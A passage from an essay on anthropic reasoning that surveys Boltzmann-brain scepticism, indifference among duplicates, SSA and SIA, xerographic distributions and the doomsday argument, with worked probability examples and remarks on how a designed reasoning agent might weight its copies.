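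Davenport and Olum's clearest example uses computers. A reversible computer can run a calculation and then run it exactly backward, so that no record remains. Suppose 1,000 such machines, each isolated inside a quantum experiment, simulate human thought and then undo it, while ten ordinary computers simulate human thought and keep the results. You know you are one of these 1,010 computers. If the undone thoughts count, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are in one of the quantum experiments, but if they don't, you are certainly an ordinary computer. Physicists would normally consider it meaningless to ask whether the undone calculation "really happened", yet here your credence depends on the answer. Davenport and Olum find neither answer satisfactory.

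### The sceptical argument

Suppose that Boltzmann brains do form, and that they count. The sceptical argument then has five steps:

1. Ordinary scientific evidence supports a cosmology in which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.
2. In such a universe, most beings in your subjective state are Boltzmann brains.
3. You should give equal probability to being each of them.
4. So you are probably a Boltzmann brain.
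5. A Boltzmann brain's memories are random, so your evidence is worthless, including your evidence for the cosmology.

An agent cannot settle whether it is a Boltzmann brain by running a test and remembering the result. Davenport and Olum suggest waiting one second, because most Boltzmann brains would have vanished by then. Carroll imagines a scientist who looks through a radio telescope a second time and finds the cosmic background radiation still there. But in a universe of this kind, most observers who remember making such a check are also fluctuations, and their memory of it formed with the rest of the brain. Writing down the result doesn't help, because the agent must later trust the record.

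Some philosophers say that people and Boltzmann brains have different evidence even when their experiences match. On this externalist view, your evidence includes the actual table in front of you, which a brain in empty space lacks. In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani replies that a large enough fluctuation would produce an entire galaxy. Its inhabitants would sit at real tables and still be wrong about the distant past, so externalism might save our knowledge of nearby objects but probably not our knowledge of cosmology.

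### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Carroll argues that nobody could have good reason to believe a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains, though he does not claim to know that he is not a fluctuation himself. Anyone who accepted such a cosmology would have to conclude that their knowledge of physics had probably formed at random, and would then have no reason to accept the cosmology. He calls such theories cognitively unstable and recommends giving them a prior of zero, or very close to it.

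An agent could instead keep the cosmology and assume that it is an ordinary observer. Carroll rejects this as cheating, because it assumes something about the agent's location that the agent cannot check.

Physicists still use the absence of Boltzmann brains as a constraint on cosmological models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) requires that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains, and uses this requirement to derive an upper limit on how long each cycle of a repeating universe can last.

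Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. In his main example, you swallow a pill from what you think is a bottle of aspirin, then read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, but then you seem to have no reason to think you took it. Yet Bayes' theorem gives a stable answer, which depends on what you believed beforehand.

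- Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could distort your vision. Then you took it, because you could not have had this experience otherwise.
- Suppose you thought many strange explanations possible, such as a labelling mistake, another drug or failing eyes, and that each was about equally likely to produce this experience. Then you should be confident that something strange is going on, but not that it is Labelscramble.
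- Suppose Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while a labelling mistake always gives the name of a real drug. Then a readable label is nearly conclusive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

In each of these cases, you only compare how likely each explanation made the experience of reading the label, which doesn't require trusting the label.

A Boltzmann brain is like a version of Labelscramble that produces random characters, because random brains rarely have coherent experiences. Elga compares the hypothesis that you are a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains with the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find evidence that the universe is large, but a Boltzmann brain would be much less likely to have any evidence so orderly. Under indifference, you should therefore probably conclude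 that the universe is small. If the astronomical evidence were too strong for that conclusion, other explanations, such as an elaborate hoax or your own insanity, would also become more probable. If you reject indifference, you can believe that you are a human in a large universe. The probabilities reach stable values in every case, which removes Carroll's main reason for a special rule. But an agent could still reject a well-supported cosmology or suspect a hoax.

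### What ordinary updating can do

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, gives a formula for the comparison. Suppose there are N_O ordered observations, the kind that people can have, and N_D disordered ones, which only Boltzmann brains have. One theory predicts no Boltzmann brains and n instances of each ordered observation. The other predicts the same people, plus enough Boltzmann brains to add p instances of every observation, ordered or not. If the probability of an observation under a theory is its share of all the observations, then an ordered observation favours the theory without brains by a factor of

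1 + pN_D / ((n + p)N_O)

For example, if there are 10 ordered observations, 990 disordered ones, n = 1 and p = 1,000, there are a million Boltzmann brains. Your ordered observation has a share of 1/10 under the first theory and about 1/1,000 under the second, which favours the first by about 100 to 1. Adding more brains would barely change this, because they have ordered and disordered observations in the same proportion. In reality, disordered observations probably outnumber ordered ones by far more than 99 to 1. Page concludes that theories full of Boltzmann brains end up less probable unless they start with an even larger advantage, for example because they are much simpler.

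But the formula relies on one particular self-location rule. The table applies three rules to the same example, with equal priors for the two theories.

| Rule | Odds of no brains to brains | Probability that you are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with every observer in the reference class | 100 : 1 | 1% |
| SSA, with only those who share your exact observation | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| SIA | 1 : 1,001 | 99.8% |

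Page's result is the first row of the table, and Elga acknowledges that his own model also assumes something like SSA. Both require the reasoner to include beings whose experience is pure noise in its reference class. Under SIA, the sceptical argument needs almost no evidence from cosmology. Maggiani remarks that a medieval peasant who noticed the shape of a cloud would already have overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

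A forum post, *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, objects that the SSA argument lets a "presumptuous physicist" rule out a long-lived universe without observing its future. It suggests leaving Boltzmann brains out of the reference class, which would keep the two theories in the example at even odds and make you certain of being human. But you cannot check that assumption about yourself either, and Davenport and Olum think the class should at least include everyone who is subjectively indistinguishable from you.

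### Whether evidence for duplicates is evidence of being one

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, accept the cosmology but reject the step that relies on indifference. They start with a low prior probability of being a Boltzmann brain and ask whether your experience should raise it. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be coherent, while a Boltzmann brain could have any experience, including an incoherent one. Coherent experience therefore lowers the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain, even if part of that experience is strong evidence that the universe is full of them.

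Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that evidence can support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe can make it more likely that you are one, without the evidence supporting your being one. This is possible because support does not always pass along a chain. Learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But a ball that landed on 1 or 2 cannot have landed on 3 or 4.

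The coherence part of Dogramaci and Schoenfield's argument is compatible with indifference. In the small example, with SSA and every observer in the reference class, your probability of being a Boltzmann brain is about 50% before you observe anything and 1% afterward. Indifference rules out being confident both that the universe is full of your Boltzmann duplicates and that you are not one of them. They want to allow this combination, so they argue against indifference directly.

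They argue that indifference has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Under indifference, they claim, H can never be more likely than not, even assuming you are a reliable ordinary observer. Yet a reliable observer who surveyed many such brains and found them all to be Boltzmann brains should surely believe H. Their proof assumes that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your random experiences provide no evidence about H, which stays improbable.

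In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard shows that this assumption can fail. Suppose that among brains with coherent experiences, ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by 1,000 to 1. You seem to see a machine report that it tested a random sample of 1,000 such brains and that all of them were Boltzmann brains. A reliable observer has less than one chance in 10^3000 of seeing this. A Boltzmann brain that seems to read a report from the machine has about one chance in 1,001, because it is as likely to imagine a count of 1,000 as any other count from 0 to 1,000. Nearly all the brains with this experience are therefore Boltzmann brains, even though Boltzmann brains are rare. The content of the evidence can make H probable, so the absurd consequence does not follow. This defeats the objection to indifference but does not prove that indifference is correct.

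Pittard agrees that nobody should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain, but thinks the danger lies elsewhere. Suppose it seems to you that scientists have found very strong evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. There are three possibilities:

- They are right, in which case indifference implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain.
- They have the evidence, but it is misleading.
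- They have no such evidence, and you are dreaming, the victim of a hoax or otherwise deceived.

You can trust your memories only if the evidence is misleading. The stronger the evidence seems, the less likely it is to be misleading by chance, and the more probability shifts to deception. Pittard compares this to collecting 100 ordinary coins from shops, fountains and sofa cushions, flipping each once in an empty wood, and getting tails every time. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 10^30, so a dream or some other deception may be a better explanation than luck, however unlikely it seemed at first.

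Pittard concedes that cosmology is currently too unsettled to create much pressure of this kind. But the argument does show that if an agent's evidence is improbable enough under every other hypothesis, ordinary updating will lead it to conclude that something is deceiving it, even if it started with a low prior for being deceived.

### Using a theory outside its range

Maggiani offers a less alarming explanation of how the evidence could mislead. An effective theory works well over a certain range of scales and fails beyond it. For example, engineers treat a steel beam as a continuous material, although that description fails at about 0.1 nanometres, the scale of atoms. Maggiani argues that astronomers can likewise accept ΛCDM for the times they can study without believing that it still holds after 10^(10^66) years.

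A deeper theory could imply that few or no Boltzmann brains ever form. Our vacuum could decay before many of them formed. Dark energy could grow until it tore everything apart, or weaken until the universe collapsed. Nobody knows whether any of these will happen, but none of them requires our observations to be dreamed or faked.

This seems the most plausible reply to the argument as it applies to us, and it needs no new rule of reasoning, but it is not a complete solution. Carroll notes that the vacuum has to decay fast, forming roughly one bubble of new vacuum per horizon-sized region in each expansion time. Otherwise, the space between the bubbles will keep growing and producing brains. Even at that rate, a bubble would have only about a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching the Earth in a given century. If the decay left empty space that lasted forever, Davenport and Olum's vacuum brains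 could still form there. Maggiani also accepts that the reply would fail if we had direct evidence of Boltzmann brains, and that ruling out every theory that predicts them still requires giving those theories a low prior as a group.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a universal prior would supply the necessary bias, even for observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) asks whether there is a right probability to assign to being a Boltzmann brain. An agent that chose a single policy for all its duplicates might not need to answer that question.

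### A ban on self-undermining hypotheses

A designer could follow Carroll's advice by building an agent whose prior assigns zero probability to any hypothesis under which most observers with the agent's evidence would have unreliable evidence. Updating can never raise a probability from zero, so the designer would have to be right in advance about every hypothesis the rule excludes.

Some of those hypotheses are reasonable. Labelscramble makes labels unreliable, but in the simplest version of Elga's case the correct conclusion is that you took it. An agent might similarly read in its log that someone has been falsifying the log. If the ban covers this case, the agent cannot take the message seriously, even when tampering is the best explanation. Maggiani cites a related objection from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, who imagines conspirators controlling all of your evidence, including your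 evidence about them. You could never gather reliable evidence of such a plot, but it might still be plausible and explain what you see. An agent whose operators or attackers can edit its memory has a practical reason to keep such possibilities open.

The ban could also distort the agent's decisions. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, suggests that the ban would naturally extend to simulated creatures with false beliefs, which people might one day be able to create. Suppose a machine creates huge numbers of these creatures if a nuclear war starts, and otherwise does nothing. If the prior rules out worlds with many misled creatures, it also rules out worlds in which war starts and the machine works.

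Suppose an agent gives war a probability of 10% and knows that the machine would work 99% of the time. It initially gives a probability of 0.1% to war with a broken machine and 90% to no war. After removing the forbidden worlds and rescaling, the agent gives war a probability of about 0.1%. It would pay a great deal for a machine that did nothing to prevent war, and the same trick would work for any other event that it could reliably detect. The designer could instead exclude every world in which someone might create many misled creatures, whether or not anyone does, but that could exclude our own world.

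An alternative is to let the agent doubt particular memories. Elga borrows an example in which a traveller reaches Shangri-La by route A or route B, chosen by a fair coin. On arrival, anyone who took route A has their memory of the route replaced by a false memory of route B, but their memories of what they sang on the way are unaffected. A traveller who takes route B is certain of having done so just before arriving, but a moment later should give it a probability of 1/2. Ordinary updating cannot produce that change, because it never lowers a probability of one.

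As Maggiani summarises it, Elga's solution is to return to the prior and update on the fact that memory has produced a certain report, without assuming that the report is true. The traveller would remember route B after taking either route, so that memory is no evidence of which route they took, but a memory of singing about peace is still good evidence of having sung about peace. An agent built this way would take "my log contains this entry" as its evidence and use what it knew about how logs go wrong to decide how far to trust the entry. It could then discard a damaged memory and keep the others, although its conclusions would be only as good as its prior beliefs about its own memory.

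### Why the ban does not cover simulations

A simulated agent can have orderly experiences, stable surroundings and accurate memories of its simulated past, so the arguments against Boltzmann brains are much weaker when applied to it. If we replace the million Boltzmann brains in the earlier example with a million simulated people who have only ordered observations, each of the 10 ordered observations has a share of 1/10 under both theories. The factor in Page's formula drops to 1 from about 100, so an orderly observation no longer counts against the theory with the extra observers.

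An agent can believe it is simulated without undermining its evidence for that belief. If the simulated computers behave like real ones, the agent could study them and correctly conclude that computers can run simulations like the one it is in. But the reliability of this evidence depends on what the people running the simulation chose to copy from the real world, which the agent may not know.

A ban on random memories alone would therefore not cover simulations. A broader ban on every world in which most observers with the agent's evidence are misled would cover some simulations, but it would also bring back the nuclear-war machine. An agent that could run such simulations would have what it needed to build that machine.

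## Whether an agent should treat itself as a random one of its duplicates

The sceptical argument about Boltzmann brains, like many of the other arguments above, uses the indifference principle to turn a count of duplicates into a probability. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected to that step in 2007, and the dispute continues. The dispute matters for any agent that may have duplicates, because the weights it gives them determine how much it can learn from an experiment.

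### Knowing only that our data occur somewhere

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, define our data as everything humanity has recorded about the world and itself. In a very large universe the same data may occur in many places, but we know only that they occur at least once. Hartle and Srednicki conclude that we should judge a theory by the probability it gives to at least one occurrence, regardless of how many more there are or what observers with different data may see.

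Hartle and Srednicki's "Are We Typical?" argues that people commit a "selection fallacy" when they reason as if some process had picked them at random from a class of observers, because there is no evidence of any such process. It illustrates this with two theories about Jupiter. Theory A says that intelligent beings live in its atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and theory B says that there are none. Suppose that under theory A there are 1,000 of these beings for every human. If you treat yourself as a random intelligent being in the solar system, the probability that you are human is 1/1,001 under A and 1 under B. Starting from even odds, you would be 99.9% sure that Jupiter is uninhabited without having looked. Two human co-authors could apparently multiply their likelihood ratios and claim odds of a million to one, although whether one is human is hardly independent of whether the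 other is.

Most defenders of indifference agree that this conclusion is absurd, but they blame the choice of reference class. Carroll points out that our data already tell us we are not jovians. Azhar and colleagues apply indifference only to observers in the same subjective state, which no jovian shares with us. (*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) keeps the wide class and adopts SIA, whose bonus for populous worlds cancels the penalty against theory A.)

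Azhar and colleagues also rewrite the parable so that indifference does apply. Theory A now says that 100 billion people carry a hidden "jovian" gene and 100 million do not. Theory B says that only the 100 million without the gene exist. A new drug cures a rare illness in people who carry the gene but gives everyone else a month of painful rash. You take the drug and get the rash, which had a probability of 1/1,001 under A and 1 under B. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the inference now seems sound, because before you took the drug, you didn't know which group you were in. The original parable is therefore a good argument against wide reference classes but a weak one against indifference among duplicates.

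### When no experiment rules anything out

The "at least once" rule also runs into the problem that Bostrom found in Big Worlds, which Bousso and colleagues put into a formula in their 2007 paper. Suppose one theory says that an electron will be found spin up with a tiny probability ε, and another says that it will be found spin down with probability ε. Normally a single measurement would decide between them. But if L laboratories across the universe do the experiment, the probability that at least one of them sees the unlikely result is

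1 − (1 − ε)^L

Let ε be one in a million. With one laboratory, this probability is also one in a million. With a billion laboratories, it is about 1 − exp(−1,000). Both theories then make it practically certain that someone sees spin up, so seeing spin up doesn't help you decide between them.

Repeating the measurement helps if L is finite. Three unlikely results in a row have a probability of 10^−18, so even among a billion laboratories, it is very unlikely that any would see them. But an experimenter would need to know L to decide when to stop, and nobody does. If L is infinite, no number of repetitions is enough. Bousso and colleagues add that under this rule, building a second laboratory would be a bad idea because it would make both laboratories' results less conclusive.

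Hartle and Srednicki had accepted much of this. In their own model, a universe goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue, and each cycle has some probability of containing an observer. How much an observation favors one theory over another depends on that probability. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and one theory says all of them are red while the other says only 100 are. You start with even odds and see red. If each cycle has a 10% chance of containing an observer, someone almost certainly sees red under both theories, so the odds stay even. If the chance is one in a million, the probability that someone sees red is about 0.001 under the all-red theory and 0.0001 under the other, so the odds become ten to one for the all-red theory.

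In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) traced the problem to probabilities that do not sum to one. In the crowded universe with 100 red cycles, "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" are both nearly certain. Page required each theory to divide a total probability of one among all possible data sets, which makes a typical observation count in a theory's favour. He agreed with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us atypical, since a high enough prior can outweigh the penalty for atypicality.

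Azhar and colleagues compare the rule to a textbook problem with two urns. One holds 2 white balls and 8 black, and the other holds 8 white and 2 black. You draw a white ball from an urn chosen at random. The usual answer is that the probability you drew from the first urn is 1/5. Someone who used only the fact that the urn contains at least one white ball, which is true of both urns, would stay at 1/2.

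### Making location part of the hypothesis

Two years after the first paper, Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, conceded that their earlier method could not discriminate between theories of a very large universe. They proposed adding a second assumption to each theory. If a theory T implies N copies of our data, a xerographic distribution ξ is a list of probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂, ..., ξ_N that we are each of those copies. The theory does not supply this list, so scientists have to assume one and test the pair:

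P(T, ξ | data) ∝ P(data | T, ξ) × P(T) × P(ξ)

*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) explains that this involves choosing who belongs to the reference class and, separately, how to spread probability over its members. Both choices affect the result. In the red and blue universe, spreading ξ evenly over all observers favours the all-red theory by ten to one, no matter how many observers the universe contains. Spreading it evenly over only the observers who see red brings back the old problem, because everyone in that class sees red under either theory.

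Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, apply the method to a theory with one ordinary observer and a large number of Boltzmann brains that share our data. A uniform ξ implies that the next few seconds will almost certainly look nothing like the past. If ξ is instead zero for every Boltzmann brain, the next few seconds should look normal. They do, so we reject the combination of the theory with a uniform ξ and keep the theory with the second ξ. Other physicists would keep the uniform ξ and discard the theory, but Srednicki and Hartle see no fundamental justification for always doing so. Hartle nevertheless assumed a uniform distribution throughout *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), written with Thomas Hertog.

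Azhar and colleagues object that a free choice of ξ can save almost any theory. Suppose a theory implies that nearly everyone measures a background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, but a few freak observers measure 5. If we measured 5, a supporter could keep the theory by choosing a ξ that places us among the few. They compare this to a million people each flipping a coin 20 times. Someone will probably get 20 heads, but nobody should expect to be that person.

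A low prior for strange distributions would limit this abuse, but then the agent's conclusions would depend mostly on the prior. For example, an agent that divides its prior equally among "I am copy 1", "I am copy 2" and so on has returned to indifference. Waiting a few seconds also can't distinguish a theory full of brains with a ξ that gives them no weight from a theory without brains and a uniform ξ. Both predict that nothing unusual will happen, so an agent can prefer one to the other only because of its prior.

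### Bets that most copies win

Hartle and Srednicki said in 2007 that no observations support the assumption that we are typical. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) answers that anyone can gather such evidence in a few minutes by comparing their personal data with figures for the world's population. This works for humans, but nobody can survey duplicates beyond the observable universe, so the case for treating them equally must rest on something else.

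Azhar and colleagues justify treating oneself as a random duplicate by counting how many people would win a bet. They borrow an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference is wearing a hat that they cannot see. Each person sees that about 80% of the other hats are white and must bet £100 on the colour of their own. If they all bet on white, 80% win, whereas about half win if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white are ahead, compared with about 41% of those who bet at random.

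Nobody at the conference has a duplicate, so Azhar and colleagues add a case with clones to answer the charge of a selection fallacy. A technician makes five clones of a sleeping person, destroys the original and puts the clones in identical rooms numbered in order of creation. The technician also shuffles the numbers 1 to 5 and gives one to each clone. The clones may bet on either number, winning $10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The technician then repeats the process with every clone, for 100 rounds in all, leaving 5^100 clones. If they all make the same bet in each round, 99.77% of them come out ahead, whether they bet on the room number or the shuffled one.

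According to Hartle and Srednicki, only the shuffled number should have probabilities, because no random process put a particular clone in a particular room. But if the technician reported the two numbers as X and Y without saying which was which, the clones could not tell them apart, even if all 5^100 of them pooled their records. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the lack of a random process makes no difference. This seems a good reply to the claim that indifference requires observers to have been randomly assigned to their situations, although it leaves open whether a clone must use the probabilities that indifference gives.

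In their more formal argument, many duplicates measure a quantity that is the same everywhere, using instruments with a standard error of 1%. Some take their readings at face value. Others believe they are atypical in a way that makes their readings run 10% too high on average, and correct for it. The probability of getting within 2% of the true value is 95% for the first group and about 3 × 10^−15 for the second. The argument's general claim is that indifference maximises the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions. The example assumes that the readings are unbiased, so correcting them would be expected to make them less accurate.

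### Whose success counts

The link between indifference and the share of correct observers follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose k of N duplicates are about to see red. Because they are identical, they all state the same probability p of seeing it, and each then pays a penalty equal to the square of its error. The average penalty is

(k/N)(1 − p)² + (1 − k/N)p²

This is smallest when p = k/N, the answer indifference gives. But the formula gives equal weight to every duplicate's penalty. If some penalties have more weight than others, the best p is the weighted share of duplicates who will see red.

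Emily Adlam builds a general criticism on this point in *Against Self-Location*. In one example, a technician makes five copies of a person and keeps them in comas for a year. The technician randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feeds them in proportion. When they wake, each bets on its own number before it can tell how heavy it is. If the copies want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10. Few people would care about mass in this way, but the same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains, which vanish before they can spend any winnings, so you could reasonably ignore them and bet as if you were certain not to be one.

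With dice, choosing a goal still leaves you to find out how the dice fall. With duplicates, Adlam argues, nothing is left to find out. If the copies care about copy i's winnings with weight c_i, the best probabilities for them to use are

p_i = c_i ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The probabilities an agent assigns to being each copy only restate how much each copy matters. Rationality does not determine these weights, though it does rule out negative ones, which would lead the copies to accept bets on which they all lose.

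Maximizing the expected share of correct observers clearly suits an operator who runs many copies and wants as many as possible to be right. An agent that cares only about its own success has no such reason to adopt this goal. Azhar and colleagues reply that if very few observers go wrong, the agent is very unlikely to be one of them. But that assumes the agent is equally likely to be any of the observers, which is the point in dispute. I think the argument shows that indifference is a sensible policy for a group, but not that each member must believe it is equally likely to be any of them.

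Even an operator may not want every copy to count equally. Suppose a hospital starts 100 copies of an agent, one to control ventilators and 99 to sort mail, and all of them must prepare before learning their jobs. Indifference gives each copy a 1% probability of controlling the ventilators, but a mistake with the ventilators could matter far more than 99 mistakes with the mail. The designer can account for this difference in the values the agent assigns to outcomes or in the weights it gives to copies. Doing both would count the difference twice, like the copies in the coin example.

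### Whether reason alone requires indifference

Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to answer the view that indifference is a basic requirement of rational belief, whatever an agent's goals. The paradox is that indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, suppose a needle is dropped on a floor made of boards, each as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a crack about 64% of the time. If every distance that the needle could span across the boards is equally likely instead, the figure is 50%. We can find out which figure is right by experiment, because a physical process drops the needle. There is nothing comparable to investigate in the case of duplicates, because no process places you in one rather than another.

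Counting each conscious observer once seems the natural way to divide duplicates, but an agent could also divide them by mass or, as Bostrom's suggestion about experience implies, by processor speed. The philosopher David Builes defends equal weights by arguing that nothing favours one duplicate over another. Adlam replies that nothing could favour one over another however we divided them, so the lack of a reason cannot show which division is correct.

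Adlam limits this argument to cases in which all the possible locations belong to the same world and feel the same from inside. Being unsure of the time when you wake up is ordinary uncertainty, because a bodily process determined how long you slept. The hat example is also ordinary uncertainty, because somebody handed out the hats.

The position creates serious difficulties for science. Adlam concludes that purely self-locating information should not change our beliefs about which world is actual. She suggests assigning probabilities to whole worlds first and then dividing them among observers, and mentions compartmentalised conditionalisation as one system for doing this. Under this system, as Dogramaci and colleagues define it, learning "I have this evidence" should affect beliefs about the world exactly as learning "someone has this evidence" would. This is essentially Hartle and Srednicki's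 2007 rule, so it faces the same problem with a billion laboratories. Adlam allows that scientists may be able to restate much of their reasoning about multiverses in terms of ordinary uncertainty, but she does not attempt it.

### Giving deceived duplicates less weight

A reasoner could also accept that there are correct weights but deny that they are equal. In a draft paper, Dogramaci and colleagues examine a rule they call Center Bias. It gives a deceived observer only a fixed fraction, called the discount factor, of the probability that an undeceived observer in the same world gets.

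Dogramaci and Schoenfield had earlier argued that indifference has absurd consequences. In the new draft, written with others, they withdraw most of that case, partly because of Pittard's reply, and look for other reasons to favour bias. One is that many standard answers to scepticism justify trusting yourself but don't justify trusting everyone who shares your evidence. Another is that a reasoner who accepts indifference and is confident that it is not deceived must expect any project that aims to create large numbers of deceived duplicates to fail, however well the engineering is going.

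The discount has to be extremely steep to help. If there are 1,000 deceived duplicates and one undeceived one, indifference gives you about a 0.1% chance of being the undeceived one. A discount factor of 0.1 raises this only to about 1%, and the factor must be below 1/1,000 for the chance to exceed 50%. With Carroll's estimate of the number of Boltzmann brains, the factor would have to be around exp(−10^122).

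Bias also causes trouble with ordinary chances. In the draft's main example, one undeceived person exists on Monday in a green room and dies that night, and then someone tosses a fair coin. Tails produces an undeceived person in a green room on Tuesday, and heads produces a deceived person in a white room under green light. Nobody else ever exists. Suppose the discount factor is 0.1 and each outcome of the toss starts with a total probability of 1/2, shared among the people who would exist. The Monday person then gets 10/11 of the probability for heads but 1/2 of the probability for tails. A person who learned that it was Monday would give heads a probability of 20/31, or about 65%, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. With equal weights, the answer would be 50%. Dogramaci and colleagues can restore 50% by setting aside some probability for your not existing, which turns the rule into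 a version of SIA.

That repair does not help with the next example. You are about to open your eyes and are certain you will see a red wall, but there is a small chance that trick lighting is making a white wall look red. If so, you will be deceived once your eyes are open but not before. With a discount factor of 0.1, a 1% credence in trick lighting drops to about 0.1% when you see red, even though you already knew you would. So you could become more confident that the lighting is normal just by choosing to look. An agent that followed this rule could increase its trust in a camera by switching it on, whatever the picture showed.

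We could remove the sudden drop by discounting a person's whole life if they are deceived at any point in it. But if a coin toss decides whether someone lives long enough to be deceived, this rule again gives the wrong probability for the toss.

"Deceived" is also hard to define. Suppose you are in a room that you know has white walls, and you press a button marked "red light", which makes the walls look red. If any mismatch between appearance and reality counts as deception, then under the rule you should lean towards believing that the walls really are red. If deception means having rational beliefs that are badly wrong, the definition is circular, because the rule is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues mention a definition based on physics, which would favour observers who live early in the universe, but do not recommend it. Srednicki and Hartle's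 answer to Boltzmann brains is similar, since it puts all the weight on locations near a big bang.

### What an agent could learn under each rule

These positions lead to three kinds of rule for an agent. It could give its duplicates within each world fixed, equal weights, treat the weights as hypotheses and learn them, or use no weights and rely only on the fact that someone has its evidence.

Suppose each copy of an agent tests three parts, one after another, from a batch that is either all sound or all faulty. Sound parts pass 99.9% of the time, and faulty ones pass 0.1% of the time. Each copy starts with even odds that the batch is sound, and there are so many copies that every possible series of results occurs somewhere. Suppose also that the agent that learns its weights gives a 10% prior to a distribution that places it among the copies whose parts always pass, and 90% to the uniform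 distribution. The table shows the odds a copy gives that the batch is sound if its parts have all passed.

| Rule | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform weights | 999 : 1 | about 1 billion : 1 |
| Learned weights | 9.9 : 1 | about 10 : 1 |
| No weights | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

The agent without weights learns nothing about the batch. If there were only a million duplicates, three passes would give it odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it would have to know roughly how many there were.

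The agent with learned weights stays at about 10 to 1, because the hypothesis that it is one of the lucky copies explains every further pass equally well. A designer could exclude distributions that refer to the results, but distributions based on location cause a similar problem. Suppose copies in the north will see red and copies in the south will see blue. After looking, each copy has evidence for a distribution that favours its own region. Each has correctly learned where it is, which it would also have learned with uniform weights. But if the copies carry the new weights over to the next question, each group will expect to be special again.

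Fixed uniform weights therefore seem the best default for an agent that must learn from experiments, even if Adlam is right that reason does not require them. But the agent can never revise them. If its evidence supports a world full of deceived duplicates, it must either doubt that evidence or conclude that it is probably deceived, whereas an agent with learned weights could keep the theory and change its weights. A designer could reduce this problem by fixing the weights only for exact duplicates within a world, and letting the agent revise its theories of what the world contains and how it counts duplicates in an infinite world.

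## Favouring worlds that contain more observers

Giving duplicates equal weight tells an agent how likely it is to be each observer in a given world, but not how likely each world is. Azhar and colleagues have a formula for this. Suppose a theory allows several possible universes, gives universe U a probability P(U), and implies that U contains n(U) observers in your subjective state. The first-person probability that you live in U is then

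p(U) = P(U) × n(U) ÷ (sum of P × n over all the universes the theory allows)

In their heart-attack example, the formula raises the probability of the larger universe from 2/3 to 4/5.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the prior probability of each universe a theory allows by the number of observers in it, and it weights rival theories the same way. Azhar and colleagues reject weighting rival theories like this because any theory could then earn a high prior just by assuming that a huge number of observers exist.

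However, it is hard to separate uncertainty about which theory is true from uncertainty about the outcome of a random physical event. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, but one implies a thousand observers like you and the other implies a million. Azhar and colleagues would leave them at even odds. Now replace them with a single theory in which a random event in the early universe produces one outcome or the other, each with a probability of 1/2. The formula gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the larger universe, although the possible worlds are the same. An agent that used this rule would need to know which of its uncertainties came from physical chance and which came from ignorance of the laws of physics.

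### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well. In Carlsmith's version (*A Stranger Priority?*, 2022), there are a trillion observers under the first theory, T1, and a trillion trillion under the second, T2. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between T1 and T2. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already a trillion times more likely than T1.

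If the experiment favours T1 by 1,000 to 1, the philosopher still gives odds of a billion to one for T2. If further results bring the evidence for T1 to a million to one, her odds for T2 fall to a million to one. Carlsmith imagines the philosopher mortgaging her house to keep betting while the physicists begin to feel sorry for her.

Under SIA, the extra observers count only if you might be one of them. Carlsmith also considers a version in which Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space that is larger under T2, and everyone can tell whether they live at the centre. Here SIA leaves the theories at even odds. But under SSA, with every observer in the reference class, people on Earth are a much smaller share of the total if T2 is true. The SSA reasoner therefore becomes the presumptuous philosopher, favouring T1 by a trillion to one if T2 implies a trillion times as many observers.

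### The doomsday argument

SSA leads to a similar conclusion about our future. Carlsmith supposes that humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or last long enough for 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics gives early extinction a probability of 10%. If the reference class is all humans, people with your evidence make up a share of it that is 1,000 times larger if humanity dies out early. SSA therefore raises the odds of early extinction from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which is a probability of about 99%.

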